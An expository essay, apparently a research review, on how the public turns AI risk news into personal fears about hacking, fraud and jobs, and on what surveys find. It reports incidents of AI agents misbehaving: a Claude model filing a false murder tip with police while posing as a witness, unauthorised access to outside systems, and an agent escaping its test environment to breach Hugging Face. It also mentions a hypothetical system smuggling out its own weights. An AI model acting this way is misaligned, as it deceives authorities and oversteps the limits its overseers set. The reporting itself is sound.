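# How the public turns reports of AI risk into worries about hacking, fraud and jobs

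## AI risk stories, personal worries and what makes a fear miscalibrated

An AI risk story is a news report, warning or research announcement about harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do or might do. Many of these stories describe systems that pursue aims nobody gave them, or that people can no longer stop. However, when members of the public describe their own worries about AI, they often mention hacked accounts, scams and lost work. One possible explanation is translation, in which a person hears an abstract warning and comes away with a concrete fear for their own money or job. Researchers know a fair amount about what people fear from AI, but much less about whether translation is the reason.

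### One story, four listeners

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was working as an agent, a program that takes a series of actions without a person approving each one. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was supposed to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site gave no description of the killer. According to Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive,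 but "did not rule out form submissions". The model arguably did not break its written instructions, even though Anthropic did not want it to send the tip.

The fake murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police had little effect. It went to spam, and police found no sign of a breach in their systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic noticed the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case among several with "minimal real-world impact".

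Four hypothetical people hear about this on the radio. The first concludes that an AI will break into her accounts. The Philadelphia case is weak evidence for this, since the form was open to anyone, but other cases are stronger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other parties' real systems, and The Straits Times mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. These incidents give her fear some basis, but they don't show how often bank accounts are at risk.

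The second listener thinks an AI will trick him. He is closer to the facts, because the model did pass itself off as a witness, which is what the police objected to. But he probably pictures a swindler, and no swindler was involved. The third expects to lose her job. She has to add her own assumption that a program able to browse the web and fill in forms unattended could do her work. Her reasoning may be sound, but it draws a conclusion about the economy from a report about a police website.

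The fourth person says that nobody controls these things. His view is the closest to what safety researchers would conclude from the case, but he exaggerates. Anthropic did fail at monitoring, since it missed the tip for ten weeks. But when it found the tip, it shut down the testing process, and it later cut live internet access for all its internal tests.

### What the words for AI danger mean

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, even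 though nobody had done anything wrong.

Definitions of misalignment vary in breadth. Bengio and colleagues include any propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) limits the term to harm that a system causes knowingly and against the developer's intent, though it counts instinctive biases learned in training as "knowing". The false murder tip easily fits the broad definition. To decide whether it fits the narrow one, someone would have to establish what the model knew about its own claims. The broad definition is safer for studying public opinion, because few people have a theory of what it means for a machine to know something.

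Misuse means harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. A fraudster misuses a chatbot by having it write a message from a fake bank to collect passwords. An accident is harm that nobody intended and the system did not predict. Shah and colleagues, who call accidents "mistakes", describe an agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a line, because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.

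Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A clear example would be an agent that copied itself to servers its owners could not reach and kept running after they tried to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In February 2026 they judged that the systems of the time showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control, and they found that experts disagreed widely about how likely it is. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The usual example is an AI system that escapes control and then causes extinction, but the term refers to the severity of the outcome, whatever its cause.

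Only misuse requires a human wrongdoer, though carelessness may play a part in misalignment and accidents. Loss of control is mostly a worry about misaligned systems, but Bengio and colleagues point out that somebody could also design or instruct a system to undermine human control. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents with general intelligence, poses catastrophic risks. They also argue that AGI which does what people want creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Shah and colleagues imagine a case that mixes the two, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

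Whether the wrongdoer is a person or the AI system itself matters because the defences differ. To prevent misuse, a developer tries to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. To guard against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose better training and supervision, backed by security measures that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they don't think this is inevitable. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a fraudster wants unless something prevents it.

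### Worry, probability and severity

Personal worry is concern about harm to oneself or one's household, while societal concern is about harm to the country or to people in general. A person can have one without the other. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Oppenlaender and colleagues of programs that turn text into images. The study found that people generally knew of the risks to society, such as lost jobs, but were "oblivious" of risks to themselves, such as legal trouble over copyright. Someone who says that AI threatens jobs may therefore not be worried about their own.

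Worry is also different from a judgement about risk, because it is a feeling, which can be strong or weak but not true or false. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and Li and colleagues adapt much the same definition from the US standards agency NIST. Suppose a woman puts her chance of losing $200 to a scam this year at 10%, and her chance of losing $50,000 in savings at 0.1%. The small loss is a hundred times as likely, but multiplying probability by loss gives $20 for it and $50 for the large one. Whatever the calculation shows, she may worry about either loss or neither.

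Pollsters may get three different rankings of the same dangers if they ask people how worried they are, how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. Tolsdorf and colleagues, as summarised by Li and colleagues, found that people thought most risks from chatbots were unlikely, apart from unhelpful answers and misinformation. This finding does not show how worried those people were.

Calibration is a well-known test of probability judgements. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happen, about seven in ten of those given 70%, and so on for every figure the forecaster uses. If someone gives 10% to each of 200 separate events, roughly 20 should occur. If only 4 do, the forecasts were too high, and if 60 do, they were too low. A forecaster can pass this test without knowing which cases are riskier. If 3% of the households in a town lose money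 to fraud each year, someone who answers "3%" for every household is perfectly calibrated. That 3% is the base rate, the frequency of a harm in a given population and period.

An answer such as "high risk" cannot be checked against the number of people harmed, because it does not state a probability. One respondent may mean a 5% chance, another 60%, and a third that the harm is unlikely but would be dreadful. The phrase also leaves open who would be harmed and by when. If 3% of respondents lose money to fraud in the following year, the respondent who meant 5% was close and the one who meant 60% was badly wrong, even though both gave the same answer. Researchers can still compare such answers across groups, dangers and years to see whether people have become more worried, but they cannot tell from them whether people are too worried.

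Even a numerical forecast is of limited help when the event could happen only once, because there are no similar cases to count. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) cites two forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction: 0.38% from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and 3% from AI experts. Readers can compare these figures and ask for the reasoning behind them. The paper concludes that the threat of AI taking over completely is low, which treats a small probability as a small risk. Whether a 3% chance of extinction is a low risk depends on how much weight one gives to severity, which the forecasts do not settle.

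### Errors of size, cause and remedy

In discussions of public opinion, "miscalibrated fear" needs a broad meaning. People may fear something too much or too little, mistake its cause, or favor the wrong remedy. Only the first of these errors resembles what forecasters mean by poor calibration.

If AI agents empty the account of one household in ten thousand this year, someone who thinks their own household will probably be among them is too afraid. Someone who takes no care over scams because they think only fools fall for them is not afraid enough. Showing that a fear is too strong or too weak requires a base rate, and good ones are scarce. Bengio and colleagues say that harms from AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. People who accuse the public of overreacting need such evidence as much as those who sound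 the alarm. Hilliard and colleagues write of "mass hysteria" over a robot doomsday. Their evidence is the nearly 34,000 signatures on an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but signatures don't measure the strength of a feeling or a probability.

People make an error of cause when they blame the wrong person or thing. Someone who hears about the Philadelphia tip and assumes that criminals had got hold of Claude is blaming a wrongdoer who did not exist. People can also overlook the humans involved, for example by picturing only a machine trying to escape in the four break-ins that Anthropic assessed. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but whoever configured the test had mistakenly connected it to the open internet.

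An error of remedy leads to a response that does not reduce the danger. Suppose a listener hears the Philadelphia story and changes all her passwords. That is a good habit, but it does nothing about agents that file false reports with the police. It was up to Anthropic to address that problem, and it stopped the process, added a validation step for future tests and disconnected its models. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right, a voter who backs research on making AI systems follow their users' wishes in the hope of reducing fraud may be making the same kind of mistake.

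A fear can be right about how likely a harm is and wrong about its cause. Someone may accurately judge their chance of losing money to fraud but imagine that a rogue machine is behind it. They will then want somebody to switch the machine off when they should be calling their bank.

### Three explanations for the same pattern

Suppose a survey finds that people who have read about misaligned AI worry more than others about being hacked. They may have turned what they read into a personal worry, but two more ordinary explanations would also fit.

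To show that translation is real, a researcher would have to find that worry about a particular personal harm rose after people heard the story, and rose more than it did in similar people who had not heard it. The harm must also be absent from the story. Anthropic's October report describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, so a reader who then worries about hacking may be responding directly to what the report describes. The natural design is a survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to read different material and compares their answers. One group would read about an agent that pursued an unintended goal, with no mention of crime or employment, and another would read something neutral. A third group might read alarming news unconnected with AI, since bad news of any kind could make people nervous about their savings.

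The first rival explanation is that people held the worry before they heard the story. Someone whose bank card was cloned last year may bring up fraud when a pollster asks about AI, but might also have brought it up in a conversation about online shopping. Hilliard and colleagues trace popular fear of robots back through decades of films such as *I, Robot* (2004), so at least one fear of AI is older than the current news. This is weak support for the explanation, because a robot takeover is not the personal harm in question and a film's popularity doesn't show when anyone began to worry. Asking the same people before and after they hear a story would give better evidence, although the story may raise the measured worry just by reminding them of an old fear.

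Alternatively, the survey itself may have produced the worry. A closed question offers respondents a list of answers. If the list includes hacking, scams and unemployment but not a system that pursues the wrong goal, nobody can choose misalignment, and the everyday fears will rank highest whatever respondents think. Open questions, which people answer in their own words, are an imperfect check, because people may lack the vocabulary for a danger they dimly recognise. The form of the question seems to matter. Earlier research had suggested that many people are aware of only a narrow set of societal risks from AI. When Li and colleagues instead gave 960 people in the United States concrete situations to think about, such as asking a fictional chatbot for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, respondents named a wide range of risks. These were separate studies with different samples,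 so the contrast is only suggestive.

All three explanations could hold at once, for different people or for the same person, but they predict different results. If the worry came first, assigning people at random to read a story should change little. If the poll's list of answers suggested the worry, the pattern should fade when respondents answer in their own words. If people translate the story into a personal worry, reading it should raise that worry even when they answer freely. A single poll with a fixed list of answers cannot distinguish the three, however large its sample.

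## What surveys find people fear most from AI

From 9 to 13 October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 American adults online how much risk they saw in the growth of AI. The respondents belonged to a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling, and the margin of sampling error was plus or minus two percentage points (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that the risks most often rated high were AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), AI eliminating many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and growing economic inequality (54%). Human extinction ranked last, at 33%.

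### Rankings from other surveys

Other surveys put other fears first. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans what impact AI would have over the next ten years on 13 areas, from medical research to household utility costs. Privacy and data security had the worst result, with 69% expecting a negative impact and 6% a positive one. The center asked about seven areas in February and March and the other six in June and July, and it warns against treating the results as a single ranking. Privacy probably still ranks worst, because the highest negative share in the earlier round was 48%, for mental health, and most respondents took part in both rounds.

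Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a much larger survey, the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents looked through 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were about each. Job loss came first in every state, from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa. Anthropic sells AI systems and so has a stake in public opinion about them, but this result does not make its products look good.

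A small study for the website Clearer Thinking, which Travis M. describes in *Study Report*, also covered more exotic dangers. In October 2025, 403 people in the United States rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control had the highest averages. The order of the items further down is less certain because many of their margins of error overlap.

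Two studies from outside the United States covered AI alongside other threats. Ipsos (2026) asked people in 30 countries about dangers that included terrorism and armed conflict. *No worries?* (Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues, 2026) reports on three Australian surveys with more than 20,000 respondents in total. In July 2025, Australians rated 15 threats to their country, and AI-enabled attacks ranked first, just ahead of a severe economic crisis.

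| Survey | What respondents did | Highest results | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | Judged the risk of each consequence | Hacking 73%, job losses 65%, losing the ability to decide 62% | Extinction 33%, last of five |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Said whether AI's impact on each area would be good or bad | Privacy 69%, children's safety online 61%, jobs 58% | Not among the 13 areas |
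| Anthropic | Flagged harms and rated their worry | Job loss 64%, dependence on AI for thinking 56%, misinformation 52% | AI "going rogue", below criminal use, surveillance and terrorism |
| Travis M. | Rated concern from 0 to 4 | Misinformation, scams, authoritarian control | Ceding control to AI 7th, superintelligence 13th of 16 |
| Ipsos | Judged threats of all kinds | Disinformation 77%, hacking 76% | AI-based defence system becoming a threat to humanity 66% |
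| Medcalf and colleagues | Rated the seriousness of 15 national threats | AI-enabled attacks 77%, economic crisis 75%, supply disruption 74% | Not among the leading threats |

### Why the top fear changes

Job loss came second in the ABC poll, first in Anthropic's, third in Annenberg's and fourth in the Clearer Thinking study. But the three polls that give percentages put it at 65%, 64% and 58%, which is close given how much their questions differ. Its rank depends largely on which other fears each survey listed. Hacking, the top fear in the ABC poll, was not an item in the Annenberg or Clearer Thinking surveys, although both included a similar item. Misinformation, first in the Clearer Thinking study, was not one of ABC's five dangers.

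Results also depend on whether people rate every item or choose a few. Anthropic let respondents flag as many fears as they liked but only three hopes from a list of 17. It warns that the two sets of numbers are not comparable. At least a quarter of respondents were worried about each of the 20 harms, so the average respondent flagged at least five. If everyone had been limited to three, the average harm would have scored 15% instead of at least 25%. The order could have changed too, because a harm that everyone ranks fourth gets no votes when people choose three.

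Even when people rate every item, pollsters have to decide which answers to count. ABC News reports the share who said "high risk", while Anthropic counts everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Suppose 60 people in 100 are slightly worried about losing their privacy and the other 40 are not worried about it. Of the same 100 people, 35 are extremely worried about unemployment and 65 are not worried about it at all. A pollster who counts everyone with any worry will put privacy first, by 60 to 35. A researcher who averages scores from 0 to 4, as Travis M. did, will put unemployment first, by 1.4 to 0.6.

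Describing AI dangers in more detail may not make people much more concerned about them. Travis M. randomly assigned about half of the participants to read a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the rest to read the definition plus a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer description, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Both groups rated the same 16 dangers, so the experiment did not test what happens when the list changes.

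### A third or three-quarters

Whether a survey asks about "risk" or "worry" matters most for extinction, because its probability is disputed and it is the worst possible outcome. A survey of Australians by Medcalf and colleagues shows how much the question can change a danger's ranking. Respondents judged 15 threats for seriousness, likelihood and consequences. A foreign military attack ranked last for seriousness and for likelihood, although 45% thought it probable within five years. But it ranked first for consequences, which 79% expected to be major or catastrophic.

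Fear of extinction by AI seems to vary in a similar way. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, more than twice the share who called extinction a high risk in the ABC poll two weeks later. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on another American poll that September, in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. In Australia, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% believed AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years.

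These figures are compatible. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely but dreadful can be somewhat concerned about it without calling it a high risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were "very concerned", which is close to ABC's 33%. Roy Morgan's question differed by setting a time limit, and Australians answered it a year earlier. A journalist could truthfully report that either a third or three-quarters of Americans fear extinction by AI, so readers would need to see the question to know what the number meant.

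### Who is doing the hacking?

The survey item "AI hacking secure computer systems" does not specify a culprit. One respondent may fear misuse and picture a gang using a chatbot to find a way into a hospital's records. Another may fear misalignment and picture a system acting alone, like the OpenAI agent that breached Hugging Face. Both can answer "high risk", as can someone with no particular culprit in mind. The 73% figure does not show how many respondents belong to each group.

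The phrase is also vague about who the victim would be. "Secure computer systems" suggests banks, power companies and government departments at least as much as a laptop at home. The figure is better evidence that people worry about society than that they worry about themselves, and it would be wrong to quote it as the share of Americans who fear for their own accounts.

When pollsters specify who would cause the harm, people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Anthropic likewise found more worry about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". In the Ipsos survey, 76% were worried about hacking "for fraud or espionage", a phrase that implies a human wrongdoer and does not mention AI.

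Most of ABC's 73% may have been thinking of criminals, but this is a guess. Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose between two culprits, and they were judging harm to humanity, which is much broader than hacking. A survey experiment could test the guess by asking half the sample to rate the risk of criminals using AI to break into computer systems, and the other half to rate the risk of AI systems breaking in without anyone's instructions. If concern about the first risk was about as high as in ABC's poll and concern about the second was much lower, fear of crime would be the more likely explanation for ABC's result.

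Loss of control ranks higher among people's concerns when pollsters ask what the government should do. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. About as many said the same of protecting workers. The abstract danger therefore ranked about equally with the concrete one, although respondents could call every goal important without giving anything up. "Human control" is also a vague phrase. It could mean preventing a system from escaping, or having a doctor check a program's diagnosis.

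### Concrete fears alongside extinction

Despite these differences, concrete harms reliably outrank extinction. In the ABC poll, extinction came last, 21 points below the next lowest item, a gap far too large for sampling error to explain. The Clearer Thinking study found broadly the same pattern, with one exception. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, came 13th, ahead of low-quality AI content and relationships with AI companions. Both of those are concrete, but people may find them less harmful.

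Ipsos's result suggests that people fear losing control of AI more when the threat is specific. Across the 30 countries, 66% believed that an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity, only ten points below the share who worried about hacking. A weapons system is easier to imagine than "human extinction due to the growth of AI". The comparison is only weak evidence, though, because the two dangers are different and respondents were judging whether a defence system could become a threat, not whether the risk was high.

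Fear of everyday harms does not seem to crowd out fear of the larger ones. A third of American adults is a large minority for so extreme a prospect. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who were more concerned about one danger tended to be more concerned about all the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So if a survey found that people who feared superintelligence were unusually afraid of scams, that might be because they were more worried about AI in general, not because they had turned one fear into the other.

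A ranking of fears cannot show that a story about AI risk caused any of them. Interviews for the ABC poll began two days after Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, but a single poll does not measure what people thought before they heard the news. Many of the fears are also older than the stories. Anthropic points out that the most common ones in its survey all have precedents in earlier technology, such as automation that put people out of work and social media that spread misinformation.

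Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, but in the quoted remarks he does not connect its killer robots with the trucks. The prospect of driverless trucks is enough to explain his fear for his job, without a story about rogue AI.

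### Party, age and use of AI

Democrats express more concern than Republicans on most measures. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

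However, the gap between the parties depends heavily on the danger. In the ABC poll, it was 30 points for economic inequality (66% against 36%), 16 for extinction (40% against 24%) and 13 for losing the ability to make decisions without AI. In the Annenberg survey, it was 21 points for harm to the environment but only 9 for privacy. The parties were divided over inequality and the environment long before AI, and those older disagreements may influence people's answers. Anthropic found that job loss was the top fear in both parties, with 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried about it.

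This may explain why some researchers see little partisanship. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) describes AI as "not a polarized issue", although its survey did find party differences in trust in scientists. Travis M. found no link between political outlook and overall concern, but conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination. The two parties seem to fear many of the same things and to disagree more about how alarming AI is overall.

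Younger Americans are often more pessimistic about AI than older ones. ABC News reports that 65% of those under 30 say AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI to have a negative impact on jobs, compared with 50% of those aged 65 and over. In a May poll, however, CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to foresee a reduction in jobs, and suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason. That does not easily explain the Annenberg result, where the youngest group was more pessimistic than the oldest despite using AI more.

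Australian surveys give mixed results on age. Roy Morgan found that older people, women and people outside the big cities were more sceptical of AI. In a poll by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, 64% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and Lyons-Jones reports that the result was much the same across ages, incomes and levels of education. Age appears to affect answers to some questions in some countries, but not how afraid people are in general.

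Anthropic's survey better supports CBS's suggestion that familiarity with AI calms people. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use it at all. For worry about dependence on AI, the figures were 46% and 62%. Anthropic suggests that using AI may give workers skills that make them feel more secure, or may show them what AI cannot do.

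But people may avoid AI because they already dislike or distrust it, and use it every day because they already expect to gain from it. Anthropic's data offer some support for this. People who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm on the list. Nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of new technology, against 30% of the general public, and Anthropic thinks this difference in outlook probably explains their lower worry.

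Daily users also do different work from non-users, and some jobs may be safer than others. Education is a less promising explanation, because it would suggest that daily users should be more worried. Those who used AI most were more likely to have been to college, and worry about job loss was nearly ten points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those who had not studied beyond high school.

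The link between using AI and worrying less about it looks even weaker in the Annenberg survey. The survey defines heavy users as people who used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, for any purpose. Of these, 57% expected AI to have a negative impact on jobs, compared with 58% of people who had not used AI at all. For privacy, the figures were 69% and 68%. The two groups look so similar partly because the percentages include people who said they were not sure, an answer far more common among non-users. Without those answers, 60% of heavy users and 67% of non-users expected harm to jobs. Non-users were also more likely to choose "very negative", by 41% to 26%. Heavy users seem a little less alarmed, but most still expect AI to harm employment.

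Wider use of AI has not brought general reassurance either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release with the same title as the September poll, reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. Using AI may still have calmed people, since bad news about AI could have outweighed that effect. To find out, researchers would have to give AI tools to a randomly chosen group of people who did not already use them, then compare their worries some months later with those of a similar group who went without.

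If such a trial showed that using AI reduces fear, the calmer people would not necessarily be better judges of the danger. Anthropic asked its respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not.

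## How people describe AI dangers in their own words

When someone ticks "hacking" on a pollster's list, the tick shows what worries them but not how they came to worry about it. Answering in their own words, the same person might say, "One of these programs broke out of its test, so what's to stop it getting into my bank?" This invented answer would be direct evidence that the person had turned a report about AI into a worry about hacking. It would also show that they blame the program and not a criminal. But if they wrote only "hackers", the answer would show no more than the tick did.

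When researchers sort thousands of answers into themes, they usually record which harm a person named but not what made the person think of it.

### Why Americans call AI unsafe

Between April and August 2025, the polling company Civiqs asked Americans to describe in their own words how they thought AI was unsafe. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) sorts 4,565 answers into 11 themes, placing each person only under the concern they expressed most strongly. It leaves out people who thought AI was safe or weren't sure. An AI program helped with the sorting, and Civiqs staff reviewed it.

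The largest group, 21%, wrote about mistakes and false information. Others wrote about malicious use (14%), lack of control and regulation (12%), dependence on AI (11%), job losses (9%), deepfakes and identity fraud (8%), and AI becoming autonomous (8%). The rest wrote about privacy, bias, the environment and cheating in schools.

Everyday harms dominated the Civiqs answers even though respondents had no list to choose from. This counts against the idea that pollsters create the pattern simply by leaving misalignment off their lists. The figure for job loss was 9%, far below the 64% in Anthropic's survey of the American public, partly because Civiqs counted each person only once. People may also not think of unemployment when asked whether a technology is "unsafe".

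The theme called "lack of control" is mostly about companies and governments. One respondent asked, "Who is monitoring the experts who are putting in the coding for the software?" The people who feared loss of control in the researchers' sense are in the autonomous AI group. Many of them mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in those films. One wrote that AI "is already trying to eliminate any limits humans put on it".

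Others blame the people who own or use AI. A respondent who was not scared of AI itself wrote that "capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me". Another objected to the owners of AI using "my personal info" and added, "It has been going on for years." This person seems to be applying an old worry about technology companies to AI.

Fear of fraud is probably more common than the 8% figure indicates, because some of the answers under malicious use are also about scams. Civiqs does not say how many. It also did not ask respondents what had prompted their worries, so the survey can't show whether anyone's fear of scams began with a story about misaligned AI.

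### The same fault in different settings

Li and colleagues came closer to recording how people reason. They gave each participant one of 24 situations, most involving an imaginary chatbot called Waso. About half the participants read only what they were supposedly using Waso for, and had to suggest something that might go wrong. The others also read what went wrong. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

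When participants had to think of a fault themselves, 28% of the answers were about poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Few participants suggested that somebody might use the chatbot maliciously or that its developer might have misused other people's data. Before seeing the situations, participants had also explained their opinion of generative AI's impact. Of those explanations, 43% were entirely positive, while 13% mentioned job losses, 12% the environment and 10% the loss of creativity or critical thinking.

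The consequences people described depended more on the setting than on what the AI did wrong. Waso made a common-sense error in two of the situations. Participants mentioned wasted time and false beliefs when the task was preparing a trivia quiz, but injury when it was cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. One participant said that asking AI for a recipe in that case "could be life and death". People generally named similar harms whether or not they had read what went wrong.

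Privacy was an exception in at least one situation, where participants were using Waso to look up places to visit. Those who read only this tended to think of wasted time. The others learned that Waso had given out a real person's name, email address and phone number, and about half of them mentioned the disclosure of private information. Each group had only about 20 people, so the numbers are rough, but some dangers seem to occur to people only after they hear of an example.

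Perhaps people who hear news about AI also picture each danger in a setting from their own lives. Li and colleagues did not test this, since none of their situations involved a system that escaped human control. They also put "issues of alignment" under generic failures instead of giving misalignment its own category.

When asked who should deal with the harms of generative AI, participants mentioned regulators and governments in 49% of answers, AI companies in 47% and users in 12%. Nearly a third of participants wanted several groups to share the work. Who should fix a problem is a separate question from who caused it, but research on blame has found similar views. Li and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users for harm from algorithms.

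The participants were unusually familiar with AI, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center study. Most of the situations also cast the participant as the chatbot's user, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why so few people thought of malicious use.

### What Claude users worry about

In December 2025 a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. It asked what they hoped AI would do for them, and then whether AI could develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 27% were concerned about unreliability, 22% about jobs and the economy and 22% about human autonomy. Malicious use came up in 13% of interviews and existential risk in 7%. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and Anthropic counted all of them.

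Concerns about "autonomy" here are about people's independence from AI, including fears that humans will become passive or that AI will make decisions without oversight. A student in Japan felt that Claude was drawing the line between the two of them, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". The student was worried about losing control of their own mind, which can happen even if the AI does exactly what its developers intended.

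Anthropic also recorded whether people had seen a harm themselves or only expected it. Of those who discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, 79% had witnessed it. About 18% of all respondents discussed losing work to AI, but only 4% had seen it happen. News reports did not count as first-hand experience, so the other 14% must have got the idea from the news, conversation or their own reasoning. The published results don't separate these sources, though doing so would help show how often AI risk stories lead to worries about work.

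Of the regular users in the 81,000 interviews, 12% complained that AI was too restricted and 11% that it was too ready to agree with them. People who had never talked to a chatbot would be unlikely to make either complaint, and 47% of Americans told Civiqs that they never had. The interviews also left out people who had tried Claude and given up on it. In Anthropic's survey of the public, daily users worried less about job loss than non-users did. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to how frightened the public is, despite their number.

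### After hearing a warning

Some people who write about AI risk have worried that the public will misunderstand their warnings. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* discusses a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It suggests that such comparisons might stop people from thinking the warning is only about lesser problems such as job loss. It offers this as a possibility, not as a finding about respondents.

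To see how people reinterpret a warning about AI, researchers would have to give them one and record how they put it into their own words. The polling firm Slingshot Strategies did part of this in March and April 2026, when 1,087 American adults spoke their answers into a microphone. The firm's report, *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), describes a question that quoted an AI executive's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. In reply, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition.

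According to Slingshot Strategies, people connected the executive's warning to their own work and households. This is the best available record of people moving from "AI is dangerous" to "this could happen to me", but it shows only the last step, in which they turned a societal concern into a personal worry. The executive had already named job loss, so respondents did not have to turn an abstract danger into a concrete one.

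The firm does not say how many people did so, and the three answers in its summary are mixed. One man, a musician and artist, said he disliked AI mostly because companies were using artists' past work without paying for new work. His complaint was about something already happening, so he may well have had it before hearing the executive's forecast. A 38-year-old woman had "already noticed AI taking over paying jobs". Another woman, aged 79, feared for the whole economy because robots don't "buy consumer goods".

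Slingshot also quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI is an existential risk and a greater danger than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. Most did not. The answers show a lot about Musk's reputation but little about what people thought "existential risk" meant. If the firm had asked them to explain the warning as they would to a friend, it could have found out whether they talked about extinction, unemployment or something else.

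Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing a loss-of-control story. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of it. Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script used warnings from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support its case for catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

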